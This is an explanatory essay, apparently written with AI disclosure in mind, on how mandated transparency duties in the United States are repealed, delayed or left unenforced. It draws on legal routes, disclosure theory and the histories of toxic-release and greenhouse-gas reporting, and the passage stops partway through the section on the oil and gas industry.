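# Why mandated transparency reports get rolled back, and what that means for AI disclosure

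## What is a mandated transparency report, and how can one be undone?

A mandated transparency report is a document that the law requires someone to produce on a set subject, for the public or a government body. This requirement is called a disclosure duty. For example, a company listed on a stock exchange publishes its accounts, a factory reports the chemicals it releases, and a telephone carrier tells its regulator when someone steals customer records. In the United States, modern mandated reporting began with the Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the 1929 stock market crash so that investors could see figures that companies had kept private. Legislators and agencies have since applied the method to pollution, bank lending, hiring and, since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI).

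Governments have also rolled back many of these duties. A rollback is any change that reduces the amount of information released. A government can repeal a duty, narrow it, delay it or stop enforcing it. Some duties lapse because nobody renews or funds them.

### Who reports, and to whom

*Targeted Transparency as Regulation*, by the legal scholars Kwoka and Dupey, reserves the word "disclosure" for rules that make private organisations release particular facts in a particular format, and uses "transparency" for laws that open up the government. The best-known transparency law is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It covers most of what is in the files but does not require an agency to write anything new. Kwoka and Dupey also describe a hybrid that scholars had mostly ignored, in which the government itself must produce narrow reports like those required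 of companies, such as an analysis of the costs and benefits of a rule it proposes.

It also matters who can read a company's report. Annual accounts are public, so investors and journalists notice if they fail to appear. Other company reports go to officials in confidence. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that polices discrimination at work, has collected a yearly form called the EEO-1 since 1966. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that employers with at least 100 workers use it to count their staff by sex, race and job category. EEOC staff may not publish a single company's figures, so outsiders see only totals and lose less if the reports stop. When a government reports on itself, as it does on wiretaps, the official who must produce the report often works for the official who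 can cancel it.

AI law relies heavily on two types of report. An incident report states that a specified harmful or dangerous event has happened, and the deadline usually runs from the event or its discovery. For example, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, requires carriers to notify the commission and affected customers after a breach of personal data. That order is now before the courts. A capability disclosure describes what an AI model can do, including how it performed on tests for dangerous abilities. It is usually required when a model is released or when a training run exceeds some amount of computing power, even if nothing has gone wrong. Companies mostly publish this information in a system card, also called a model card, which comes out with the model and describes its tests,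 risks and safeguards.

Outsiders can spot a missing system card because they can see that a model was released without one. A missing incident report is much harder to spot, because when reports stop coming, readers cannot tell whether the incidents have stopped too.

### Four legal footings

How easily a reporting duty can be undone depends first on the kind of legal act that created it. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* summarizes the view of the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, that a new president can revoke a predecessor's orders immediately but cannot repeal a statute alone.

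A reporting mandate is hardest to undo when it is set by statute. In Congress, repeal takes a majority in both houses, the president's signature and, for most bills, 60 of 100 senators willing to end debate. The attempt can fail, and it takes months when it succeeds.

An agency rule also binds companies, but the agency writes it under powers granted by a statute. The agency can later repeal the rule through rulemaking, a procedure that takes months at least.

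An executive order is an instruction the president issues under power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the office. The next president can cancel it on the first day, and the cancellation takes effect without waiting for publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) illustrates this with a disclosure duty. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Each of the next three presidents reversed his predecessor's action within weeks of taking office: Bill Clinton in February 1993, George W. Bush in February 2001, and Barack Obama in January 2009.

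A company can withdraw a voluntary promise at any time, without following a procedure or giving reasons. After the federal order on AI was revoked in January 2025, the law firm Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI* called the practical effect of seven large companies' earlier voluntary commitments unclear.

Many reporting duties depend on more than one government action. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to file whatever reports the EEOC prescribes, an EEOC rule prescribes the form, and the White House budget office has to approve the form. Without the rule, the statute would remain in force, but employers would have nothing to file under it.

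### Repeal, delay and higher thresholds

A president can revoke an executive order with a signature. President Trump rescinded 78 of his predecessor's orders on his first day back in office, including the AI order.

Repealing a rule is slower because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a new rulemaking. Harvard EELP (2025), an environmental and energy law programme, quotes the Supreme Court as saying in 2015 that agencies must generally use the same procedures to repeal a rule as they used to issue it. The agency drafts a proposal, which the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, reviews if the rule is significant. The agency then publishes the proposal with its legal basis, takes public comments, answers the main objections and publishes a final rule with its reasons. Opponents can sue, and a court can set the repeal aside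 if it finds the agency's reasons inadequate.

The EEOC is now trying to end the EEO-1 this way. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Rescission of Data Collection Leaves White House Review* (2026), OIRA received the plan on May 14 and cleared it on June 9. The commissioners voted 2–1 on July 21 to propose it, which opened 30 days of public comment, with final approval to follow. This is fast for rulemaking but still much slower than ending a report with a signature. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, trace the form through ten administrations of both parties.

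An agency that does not want to wait may try to postpone the date when companies must start reporting. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* explains that an agency can generally withdraw a final rule without public comment before it is published in the Federal Register. Courts have been stricter about delays after publication. Congress can postpone any requirement by statute, as it did when it delayed a charge on methane emissions until 2034.

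Raising a reporting threshold, the size or computing power above which a duty applies, requires the same rulemaking or legislation as repeal. But it attracts less attention because the duty remains in law. If the EEOC raised its threshold from 100 employees to 500, employers between those sizes would no longer have to report, even though the form would stay the same.

### The Congressional Review Act

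Congress can undo recent rules faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. An agency must send each new rule to both houses before it takes effect. Members then have 60 days, excluding long adjournments, to introduce a resolution of disapproval. A fast-track procedure lets the Senate pass the resolution by a simple majority, and the rule is void once the president signs the resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2020) adds that even provisions already in effect are treated as if they had never taken effect.

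A president will rarely sign a resolution overturning his own agencies' rules, so the act matters most when the White House changes party. Under its lookback provision, if an agency submits a rule with fewer than 60 legislative days left in the session, the new Congress gets a fresh window to overturn it, starting on the 15th day of the new session. The successor's allies in Congress can therefore vote to repeal a disclosure duty that an agency finishes in a president's last months.

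Congress used the act against 20 rules between 1996 and 2024. It used the act 22 times in 2025 alone, according to Hart-Curran's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). Congress has also used it against older documents. The review period starts only when Congress receives a rule, and agencies never sent over many documents that they did not regard as rules. If the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, now decides that such a document was a rule, the period starts, however old the document is. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes a mining moratorium that both houses voted to overturn in April 2026, more than three years after the Interior Department issued it. In 2025 Congress also disapproved three federal waivers for California's vehicle standards, although the audit office had said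 that they were not rules.

This route is worse than ordinary repeal because the agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorises it. The act does not define the phrase, and it bars courts from reviewing actions taken under it, so for two decades only Congress judged whether a new rule was too similar. The Labor Department in 2019 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 each reissued a disapproved rule in altered form, and Congress did not disapprove either new version.

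The first court ruling on the phrase concerned incident reports. In 2016 the FCC adopted a long order on broadband privacy that included a section on data breaches. Congress disapproved the order in 2017. In 2024 the FCC adopted an order on breach notices alone, and trade associations sued, arguing that the 2017 disapproval barred it. In August 2025 two of three judges on the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared the two orders as a whole and found them different. They added that even the breach rules differed, since the new ones covered telephone relay services for people with hearing or speech impairments and gave carriers more freedom in how they notified customers. The dissenting judge would have compared only the breach rules, and called the changes to them technical.

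The full Sixth Circuit vacated that ruling and took over the case in a July 31 order, *Ohio Telecom Ass’n et al. v. FCC et al* (2026), and heard argument in October. If the dissenter's reading wins, a single vote by Congress against a long rule would bar every part of it, including parts to which no member objected. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* warns that the consequences could reach far beyond telecoms. Under that reading, an agency that puts a reporting duty in a larger, more contested rule could permanently lose the duty along with the rest.

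### Expiry, empty offices and non-enforcement

Reporting duties can also expire. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which Congress wrote to limit form-filling, requires an agency to get OIRA's approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies, or makes them disclose something to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024), the agency must take public comment for 60 days and then apply to OIRA, which has 60 days to decide while a second, 30-day comment period runs. Approval comes with a control number and lasts at most three years. If a form has no valid number, the government may not penalise anyone for leaving it blank. In 2019 the EEOC dropped its collection of pay data by announcing that it would not seek renewal (BenefitsPRO, 2019).

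The protection is narrower than it sounds. ACUS's *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, finds only two cases in which defendants escaped penalties because a number was missing, both about mining on Forest Service land. If OIRA turns against a form that an existing rule requires, it has to tell the agency to start a rulemaking. And where a statute itself commands the report, the penalties survive without any number at all. A law that says companies "shall report" is thus sturdier than one that says an agency "may require reports". (The developers of the most capable AI models might number fewer than ten, but the budget office's regulations treat any rule of general application as reaching ten.)

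A sunset clause ends the law itself on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A 1995 act used this method to end many of the periodic reports that federal agencies had to send Congress. Cutting money or staff is less visible. Congress can refuse to fund a programme or forbid an agency to spend on it, and an agency head can reassign the people who read the filings, so that companies are still required to file a report that nobody is there to receive.

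The easiest way to undo a mandated report is to stop enforcing the requirement. An official announces or informally signals that the agency will not pursue companies that fail to file, as the Treasury did in March 2025 for reports on the true owners of US companies. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision, courts have presumed that they cannot review such choices. But companies are still legally required to file. A later government can resume enforcement at once and can usually seek civil penalties for violations up to five years old, which gives a cautious company some reason to keep filing.

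### Pre-emption and the courts

Congress can also undo state reporting duties, because valid federal law overrides state law. It can remove state rules on a subject without replacing them. This is called pre-emption, and some lawmakers have proposed it for AI.

Companies can also challenge a state or federal duty in court. A preliminary injunction suspends the duty while the case runs, and a final judgment can end it. The FCC dropped its workforce reports for broadcasters after an appeals court struck the rule down, according to Law360's *FCC Officially Ditches Race, Ethnicity, Gender Reporting Reqs*. The judge's grounds affect whether the duty can return. An agency that skipped a procedural step can complete it and try again. But if the court finds that the report violates the First Amendment as compelled speech (speech that the state forces someone to make), no later government can bring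 the duty back in the same form.

The times below cover the rollback itself, excluding any lawsuits that follow. The last column covers only the duty to report, because figures that nobody recorded in the missing years are usually lost.

| Route | Who acts | Time needed | Can a later government restore the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New executive order | President | One day | Yes, by another order |
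| Repeal by rulemaking | The agency that issued the rule | Months, often more than a year | Yes, by a new rulemaking |
| Congressional Review Act | Both houses and the president | Weeks, once the window is open | Only in a substantially different rule, or with a new statute |
| Sunset | Nobody; the legislature fails to renew | Fixed in the law | Yes, by a new statute |
| Expiry of paperwork approval | The agency, by not reapplying | Three years at most | Yes, after about four months of review |
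| Loss of funds or staff | Congress or the agency's head | One budget cycle; less for staff | Yes, after rehiring |
| Postponed deadline | Agency or Congress | Months | Yes; the duty is still on the books |
| Higher threshold | Agency or legislature | As long as repeal | Yes, by the same procedure |
| Non-enforcement | Agency or prosecutors | One day | Yes, at once |
| Pre-emption | Congress | Months to years | Only if Congress lifts it |
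| Court injunction | A judge, at a company's request | Weeks to months | Depends on the grounds |

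## Why is it politically easier to weaken a disclosure duty than to defend it?

A company that has to file a report knows what the report costs, and it usually belongs to a trade association that can complain on its behalf. The people who might benefit are scattered, and many of them have never heard of the report. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) builds a theory of disclosure on this imbalance, an idea it borrows from the political scientist James Q. Wilson. Wilson argued that when a regulation costs a few people a lot and helps many people a little, its opponents have a much stronger reason to organise than its beneficiaries do, and he found it almost astonishing that such regulations ever pass.

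Disclosure laws pass mostly because of crises. Congress made factories report their toxic releases after the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and tightened accounting rules after the energy trader Enron collapsed. After a scandal, the public listens to politicians and companies are on the defensive, but only for a while. Once news coverage fades, companies still have to pay for the reports, and they have respectable arguments against reporting, such as protecting trade secrets and privacy.

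A disclosure duty can also become less effective even if nobody changes the law, because companies find loopholes and markets change. Fung and colleagues therefore ask whether, over time, more people act on the information, the information becomes more accurate, and the reports cover more of the original problem. They call a duty that improves in these ways "sustainable", though a duty can remain law for decades without improving.

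The 2007 book *Full Disclosure* compared fifteen American policies and three international ones, and found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken than to improve.

### How six duties fared

The 2002 paper covers six cases in detail. The ratings below are its authors' own judgments at that date.

| Duty | Enacted | More use? | More accurate? | Wider scope? | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
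| Company accounts | 1933–34 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Institutional investors, analysts, stock exchanges |
| Mortgage lending | 1975 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Community groups, later some banks |
| Toxic releases | 1986 | Yes | No | Yes | Environmental groups, the Clinton administration |
| Nutrition labels | 1990 | Mixed | No | Mixed | Health and consumer groups, some food makers |
| Union finances | 1959 | No | No | Barely | Almost nobody |
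| Hospital errors | Never | – | – | – | Nurses and consumer groups |

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act passed the Senate by only 47 votes to 45, over the banks' objections. At first banks reported only the number and value of their loans in each census tract, and anyone who wanted the figures had to ask for them at the bank. In 1977 Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act, which required banks to meet the credit needs of the areas where they operated. Regulators would look at a bank's lending record when it wanted to merge with another bank.

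Banks' duty to report their mortgage lending had few supporters in 1975, but it gained some as the figures became useful. A neighbourhood group that could show a bank was avoiding its area could use them to ask regulators to block a merger, and in 1989 the Federal Reserve refused one on community lending grounds. That year, community groups also got the race, sex and income of loan applicants added to the reports through a bill to rescue the savings and loan industry. Some banks found that they could lend profitably in poorer districts, and occasionally defended the law.

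Nothing like this happened with union finances. Congress passed the union disclosure law after Senate hearings exposed racketeering, and it expected members to read the accounts and throw out corrupt officers. But for four decades members had to visit a Labor Department reading room to see the accounts or pay for copies by the page, and a large union's form typically ran to well over a hundred pages. In 1997, when the law covered 13 million members, the department answered about 8,000 requests. Most users of the reports were academics or business groups. Few unions had an internal opposition organised enough to use the numbers. Many accounts were also not filed on time, and congressional auditors estimated in 2000 that a quarter of unions were delinquent in filing.

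The hospital proposal failed even though it addressed a much deadlier problem. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it called for public reporting of serious errors. Two weeks later half the public had heard of its report. Members of Congress introduced at least seven bills. But the main associations of doctors and hospitals opposed any system that would identify individual hospitals, and within months the effort had stalled. The patients who stood to gain were hard to organise because errors happened to them one at a time and many never found out. Large employers, who paid for much of the care, had the money and the motive to push for the law, but they chose to set up their own programme instead.

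Disclosing the addresses of released sex offenders, by contrast, burdens people with almost no political influence, as the book's chapter *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* points out. Washington State passed its disclosure law in 1990 and strengthened it in six different years between 1994 and 2005.

### Why accounting rules grew after each scandal

Unlike union and hospital reporting, financial reporting had organised readers who had money at stake and stayed interested between scandals. A crisis alone does not explain why it did so well, because unions and hospitals had crises too.

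Between 1962 and 1969, mergers absorbed 22% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, and the resulting conglomerates often used creative accounting to inflate their earnings. When their share prices collapsed, pension funds, analysts and the Federal Trade Commission all wanted better figures, and together they outweighed the conglomerates and some of the big accounting firms. Congress had already required bidders in 1968 to disclose cash offers that would change the ownership of more than 10% of a company's stock, and two years later it lowered the threshold to 5%. After the market fell in 1969 and 1970, a new and better-funded standards board replaced the accounting industry's own.

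Companies also disagreed about how much to reveal. In 2002 Coca-Cola announced that it would count executives' stock options as an expense. This lowered its reported profits but impressed investors who had just watched Enron fail, and it gave Coca-Cola a reason to want its rivals to do the same. When some companies expect to gain from a stricter rule, it is harder for the industry to lobby as a bloc.

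Fung and colleagues conclude from cases like these that a disclosure duty needs three things to improve. Users need strong organisations or politicians to represent them. The information has to be simple enough to understand and compare, which is easier when everything is in dollars. And at least some disclosers have to benefit. The 2007 chapter uses the first and last conditions to predict a duty's prospects. Duties with organised users and some willing disclosers, such as nutrition labels, should improve fairly reliably. Campaign-finance reporting has organised users but few politicians willing to disclose, so it strengthens and weakens with each scandal. A duty with only willing disclosers is fragile, and a duty with neither, like union reporting, should slowly weaken.

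This fits the cases well, but the fit may be overstated because each policy was classified after its outcome was known. The mortgage case also suggests that strong users can result from a successful duty as well as cause its success. The evidence ends in 2006.

### When disclosure changes sides

The theory treats supporters and opponents as groups with fairly stable interests. But the political meaning of disclosure has changed over the past century, and so have the people likely to defend it. In *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018), the legal scholar David Pozen calls this change "ideological drift", a term he takes from the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin. An idea drifts when people first associate it with one political side and later associate it substantially with causes on the other.

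In the early twentieth century, reformers such as Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, wanted publicity to help a stronger state control big business, and were ready to add tougher rules where publicity failed. From the 1980s, officials increasingly offered disclosure as a replacement for them. In 2017, for example, the chair of the FCC proposed to drop rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally, and to require the providers to publish their practices instead. Similarly, in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending and said that disclosure would let citizens and shareholders react to that spending properly.

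A disclosure duty can therefore pass with support from both business groups and advocates of stricter rules, yet have few defenders in either camp a decade later. A business group that accepts a report as the mild alternative has a reason to support it only while a stricter rule is under consideration. Pozen notes that industry groups have attacked some disclosure requirements as burdensome or misleading, and cites work by the legal scholar Amanda Shanor showing that many of the same business advocates had earlier encouraged this lighter style of regulation. Those who wanted the stricter rule may see the report as a poor substitute and not fight very hard to keep it.

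The party that created a disclosure duty won't necessarily be the one that defends it. After the 2010 ruling, activists on the left demanded stronger campaign-finance disclosure, while several libertarian groups on the right challenged the existing rules in court. Governments also sometimes strengthen a duty because they dislike the people who have to comply. In 2003, for example, the Bush administration ordered unions to give far more detail about their spending. According to *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, non-union businesses supported the change, and even some long-time campaigners for union democracy opposed it.

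### The case for repeal

Some disclosure duties should be repealed. Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, make the most sweeping argument against disclosure. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book of the same name, that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) mainly criticizes rules that require a business or professional to give standard information to someone facing a choice, such as a borrower comparing loans or a patient considering surgery. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred such requirements in the statutes of three states. Many of the resulting forms are too long to absorb. One report card on health plans in Minnesota ran to 16 pages and compared 38 plans on 20 measures, and consumers found it cumbersome.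 People have limited attention even for a short form because they receive so many others. Legislators rarely notice this combined burden because they consider one form at a time.

Meanwhile, producing disclosures costs money. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent $114,528 setting up a programme to comply with a single law, which required it to tell patients about advance directives (instructions for their care if they become unable to decide). Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on an organisation's size, so it burdens small ones more. Official forecasts of the cost can also be far too low. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first estimated the average extra cost of the accounting law passed after Enron at about $90,000 per company, but later estimates were many times higher. Duplicate requirements raise costs further. Food makers came to support a federal nutrition label partly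 because they feared having to follow conflicting state ones.

The published figures can also mislead. A hospital's death rate may look bad because its best doctors attract the sickest patients. Factories report toxic releases in pounds, although a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Disclosure can also protect bad conduct. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that courts can strike an oppressive term from a contract if the seller hid it, but a seller who has handed over the required form can say that nothing was hidden. They also suspect that legislators who have required a form think the problem is solved and never pursue a better remedy.

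Executive pay is a difficult case for defenders of disclosure. The 2007 chapter presents the SEC's 2006 decision to require fuller reporting of pay as an example of improvement, but Pozen cites a later study by Brandon Gipper which found that the rule led to even higher pay. Fung and colleagues partly answer this by saying that a policy must improve in use, accuracy and scope to succeed, but that these improvements don't guarantee success. A duty can therefore score well on their measures while failing at its purpose, and a government that repealed it would lose less than the scores suggest.

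### Who actually reads the reports

Critics say that Ben-Shahar and Schneider generalise too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* says they ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure does seem to work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves accept that the hygiene grades Los Angeles County puts in restaurant windows seem to have influenced diners and led restaurants to clean up. Pozen mentions a randomised experiment in which researchers sent some Medicare patients a letter with their own likely drug costs under different insurance plans, and those patients were more likely to switch plans. Both examples involve very simple information that arrives when people can use it, unlike a 16-page report card.

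More importantly, whether ordinary people read a disclosure is often the wrong test of its value. Borrowers did not have to study the mortgage data for it to affect them. In 1988 two reporters at the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* documented widespread redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain districts, and the story received national attention. In 1992 the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that race strongly influenced lending decisions. Community groups used findings like these in negotiations with individual banks. One person's use of information does not reduce what is available to others, so a few skilled readers can analyze the data on behalf of thousands of people who will never open the file.

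Much of the general criticism of disclosure therefore does not apply to reports of this kind. An analyst with a database is not overloaded the way a patient with a consent form is, and may well want more detail. The objections about cost and misleading measures still apply.

But specialist readers have their own interests. A stockbroker who earns commission on sales may keep quiet about a company's bad news. Pozen observes that businesses are a large share of the users of the Freedom of Information Act, which reformers had promoted as a tool for citizens and the press. The most effective defender of a disclosure duty may be a firm that resells the data or wants to watch its competitors.

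Before cancelling a report because nobody reads it, an agency should find out who uses its data. Page visits are a poor guide to this, and a report may be worth keeping even if only a regulator, a newsroom and two research groups depend on it. If specialists have no use for it either, as was largely true of union accounts for decades, the case for keeping it in its current form is weak.

### What would count against the theory

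If Fung and colleagues are right, the first duties to be weakened are likely to be those where users are unorganised, every discloser loses by reporting, and the scandal that prompted the duty has faded from memory. By extension, reports that companies file in confidence are probably more vulnerable than public ones, because outside groups cannot come to depend on them. Reports that a government makes about itself are probably more vulnerable still, since the government can often change the rule. Where users are well organised, companies are likely to ask for higher thresholds or looser methods before they ask for repeal, because a technical change is harder to campaign against.

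Ben-Shahar and Schneider predict nearly the opposite, that mandates "tend to grow and rarely shrink", because every scandal produces a victim whom one more warning might have saved, while the people who pay for the warnings remain anonymous. Both predictions could hold for different duties. Adding a line to a consumer form costs each seller little, so few will fight it. A detailed public account of a company's own conduct can lose it money and damage its reputation, so the company has a strong reason to lobby against the duty. A form can also get longer every year while fewer people use it.

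Union reporting is a problem for the theory, at least as an account of which duties survive. It had neither organised users nor willing disclosers, yet it lasted for more than forty years and then a president expanded it. Neglect may have helped to preserve it, because repealing a statute takes effort and unions had little reason to press for the repeal of a law whose reports so few people read. The theory seems better at explaining why duties decay than at predicting which ones a government will abolish.

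This explanation would fail more clearly if a duty with organised users and willing disclosers were rolled back anyway. Federal emissions reporting is a useful test because oil companies have defended it. The explanation would also fail if duties were rolled back whenever the White House changed party, however strong their supporters were. Detecting that pattern would require comparing duties with the same legal footing. Fifteen American policies are too few for such a comparison, though statistical studies of how long laws survive can draw on many more.

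## What happened to pollution and greenhouse gas reporting?

American factories have had to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s, and large greenhouse gas emitters have had to report their emissions since 2010. Republican administrations tried to cut back both requirements. Congress reversed the cuts to toxic release reporting after two years. The attempt to cut greenhouse gas reporting is unfinished. Companies are still legally required to report, but no greenhouse gas reports have come due since May 2025.

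### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of the chemicals that factories and some other industrial sites release or manage as waste. Companies must report to it under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which Congress passed in 1986, two years after the Bhopal leak. Because the act itself requires the reports, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the database, cannot abolish the inventory by rule. The act covers a site with at least ten full-time employees if, in a year, the site makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or uses more than 10,000 pounds of it in some other way. EPA can change these weight thresholds, as long as the reports still cover a substantial majority of each chemical's releases.

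In 1994 EPA used that power to create a short form. On the standard form, a site states how many pounds of a chemical went into the air, the water, the ground or a recycling plant. On the short form, it has only to name the chemical and certify that its waste was below a limit. The limit was 500 pounds a year, counting everything the site released, treated, recycled or burned for energy.

In December 2006 EPA raised the limit for using the short form to 5,000 pounds, of which no more than 2,000 could be releases into the environment. It also opened the form to some chemicals that persist and build up in living things, such as lead and mercury, if a site released none and had no more than 500 pounds of other waste. EPA argued this would save companies time while keeping detailed figures for about 99% of releases by weight. It had also considered collecting the reports every other year, but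 dropped the idea after members of Congress objected.

People who live near a plant want to know what it releases, and small releases can matter a great deal to them, even though the national total would have barely changed. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office told Congress that more than 3,500 sites could stop giving any detailed figures, and that the short form could replace over 22,000 of nearly 90,000 reports. Each site would save less than $900 a year on average. Twelve states sued EPA that November.

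The Republican-controlled House had voted 231–187 in May 2006 to deny EPA money for the change, but the Senate did not follow. In March 2009, once Democrats held the White House and both houses, Congress used a short provision in that year's spending act to nullify the 2006 rule and restore the 500-pound limit. The higher limit therefore applied to only two years of reports. In 2019, Congress passed a law, signed by President Trump, that added more than 170 PFAS, a family of very long-lasting industrial chemicals, to the inventory.

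This is roughly what Fung and colleagues' theory would predict. The inventory had organised users, including environmental groups and state governments, and its opponents sought a higher threshold instead of repeal. The change of party in Washington clearly mattered too, though the 2006 vote suggests that the inventory had support beyond one party.

### A reporting programme with a weaker legal footing

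The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program began with a spending act in December 2007, when Congress set aside $3.5 million for EPA to write a rule requiring companies in all sectors of the economy to report greenhouse gas emissions above "appropriate thresholds". Under an accompanying statement, EPA was to use its existing powers under the Clean Air Act. Congress renewed the instruction in the 2009 spending act, which also restored the toxic release reports. EPA issued the rule later that year and began collecting data in 2010 (ESG Post, *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*).

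A provision in a spending act normally governs one year's money, and the one behind greenhouse gas reporting required EPA to write a rule but didn't specify how long to keep it. The programme's lasting authority is section 114 of the Clean Air Act. Unlike the toxics law, section 114 allows EPA to demand information from polluters but doesn't require it to.

According to the Federal Register (2026), about 8,200 facilities, fuel and gas suppliers, and carbon dioxide injection sites report each year. Most are large industrial plants that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. They calculate their emissions using methods EPA prescribes and file the results online. EPA checks the figures, asks about apparent errors, and publishes the data.

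Columbia Law School's *Climate Disclosure in Retreat* (2026) estimates that the programme covers 85% to 90% of national emissions. It also points out that the reporting threshold gives companies a reason to move their dirtiest production to smaller plants that are exempt.

### The proposal to end it

On September 16, 2025, EPA proposed to end the reporting requirement for 46 of the programme's 47 industry groups, or "source categories". In the remaining category, oil and gas (Subpart W of the rule), local gas distributors would stop reporting permanently, and the rest of the industry would stop until 2034.

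EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) rests partly on the claim that no statute requires the data, except from the parts of the oil and gas industry that will owe a methane charge from 2034. Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets EPA collect information to develop emission standards, check compliance, or carry out other provisions of the act. EPA reads this authority narrowly and now says that, for many industries, it never showed a clear intention to use the data for any of these purposes.

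If EPA is right that no statute requires the reports, it can stop collecting them, but a later administration could require them again with a new rule. The narrow reading of section 114 could do more lasting damage, because if a court agreed that the section does not authorise such reports, a later EPA could not restore them unless Congress passed a new law.

Both arguments have reasonable answers. Congress asked for reports from every sector and has never withdrawn the request, although it made the request in a spending act. The power to collect information for carrying out "any provision" of the Clean Air Act is broad, and EPA relied on it for 15 years under presidents of both parties. If EPA has no use for the data, that is partly because it has been repealing the rules that might use them. In February 2026 it rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public,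 and in September it repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants (Jones, 2026, *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift*).

EPA also argues that the programme costs too much. In a March 2025 fact sheet, EPA (2025) put the cost outside oil and gas at $46 million a year, or more than $690 million in all, for about 5,700 companies and sites. That is roughly $8,000 each per year, a small expense for a plant that emits 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide, though still a waste if nobody needs the report. When it announced the proposal, EPA claimed much larger savings of up to $2.4 billion, which suggests that most of them would come from oil and gas.

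The savings may be smaller in practice, because EPA says companies could keep collecting the information themselves. Any company that did so for its investors or foreign customers would still bear much of the cost. EPA suggests that other agencies could use voluntary standards that might be more accurate. But figures are hard to compare when companies choose what to publish and which methods to use, and the heaviest emitters have the least reason to volunteer theirs.

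EPA has also said the programme has "no material impact" on health and the environment, according to ESG Post. Reporting doesn't itself limit emissions, but Columbia Law School says some evidence links strict reporting to lower emissions, particularly where the rules are mandatory and uniform and require numbers. It also warns against relying on disclosure alone.

### Three postponements and no decision

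EPA received more than 50,000 comments on the proposal, and the Clean Air Act requires it to answer the significant ones when it issues a final repeal. Postponing the reports was much quicker, and EPA had already done so once. Its *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting* lists a March 2025 rule that moved the deadline for 2024 figures from the end of that month to May 30.

The figures for 2025 were due on March 31, 2026. On February 27, EPA moved the deadline to October 30. It explained in the Federal Register that it now expected to settle the main proposal by July, which would give companies about three months to adjust. Few of the 50,000 comments mentioned the deadline, and all of those that did supported an extension. EPA classed the rule changing the deadline as not significant, so the rule did not need White House review.

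EPA had not issued a final rule by the end of July. On October 8 it moved the deadline again, to March 10, 2027, so no reports came due on October 30, according to a notice on its filing website (EPA, 2026). This time it used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and then opened a 45-day comment period. Jones reports that the repeal was still only a proposal on October 13. EPA does not appear to have finalized it by early December.

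Because of these delays, data for 2025 that would normally have come out in autumn 2026 will not appear before autumn 2027, since EPA usually publishes the figures seven or eight months after the deadline. EPA says one purpose of the latest extension is to let companies benefit from any cuts it makes to the 2025 requirements. The data may never appear, because if EPA completes the repeal as proposed before March 10, companies will never have to submit it.

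The damage is reversible for now. The February rule changed only the filing date, so companies must still measure emissions and keep records. If they have complied, a government could later ask for the 2025 figures.

The government stopped its own reporting with much less procedure. EPA used the company data to help compile a national emissions inventory, which *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) describes as the most complete in the world. EPA has now failed to release the inventory two years in a row, according to *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas* (Lyon, 2026). Researchers at the university produced their own report instead. They can analyse data that others have collected, but they cannot require companies to report new data.

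### Why oil and gas companies defended the programme

Many oil and gas companies publicly asked EPA to keep the programme, but records show that the industry was also working to weaken its methane rules. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects government documents, obtained the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Santarsiero (2026) describes them in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, written for DeSmog, a news site that investigates the fossil fuel industry.

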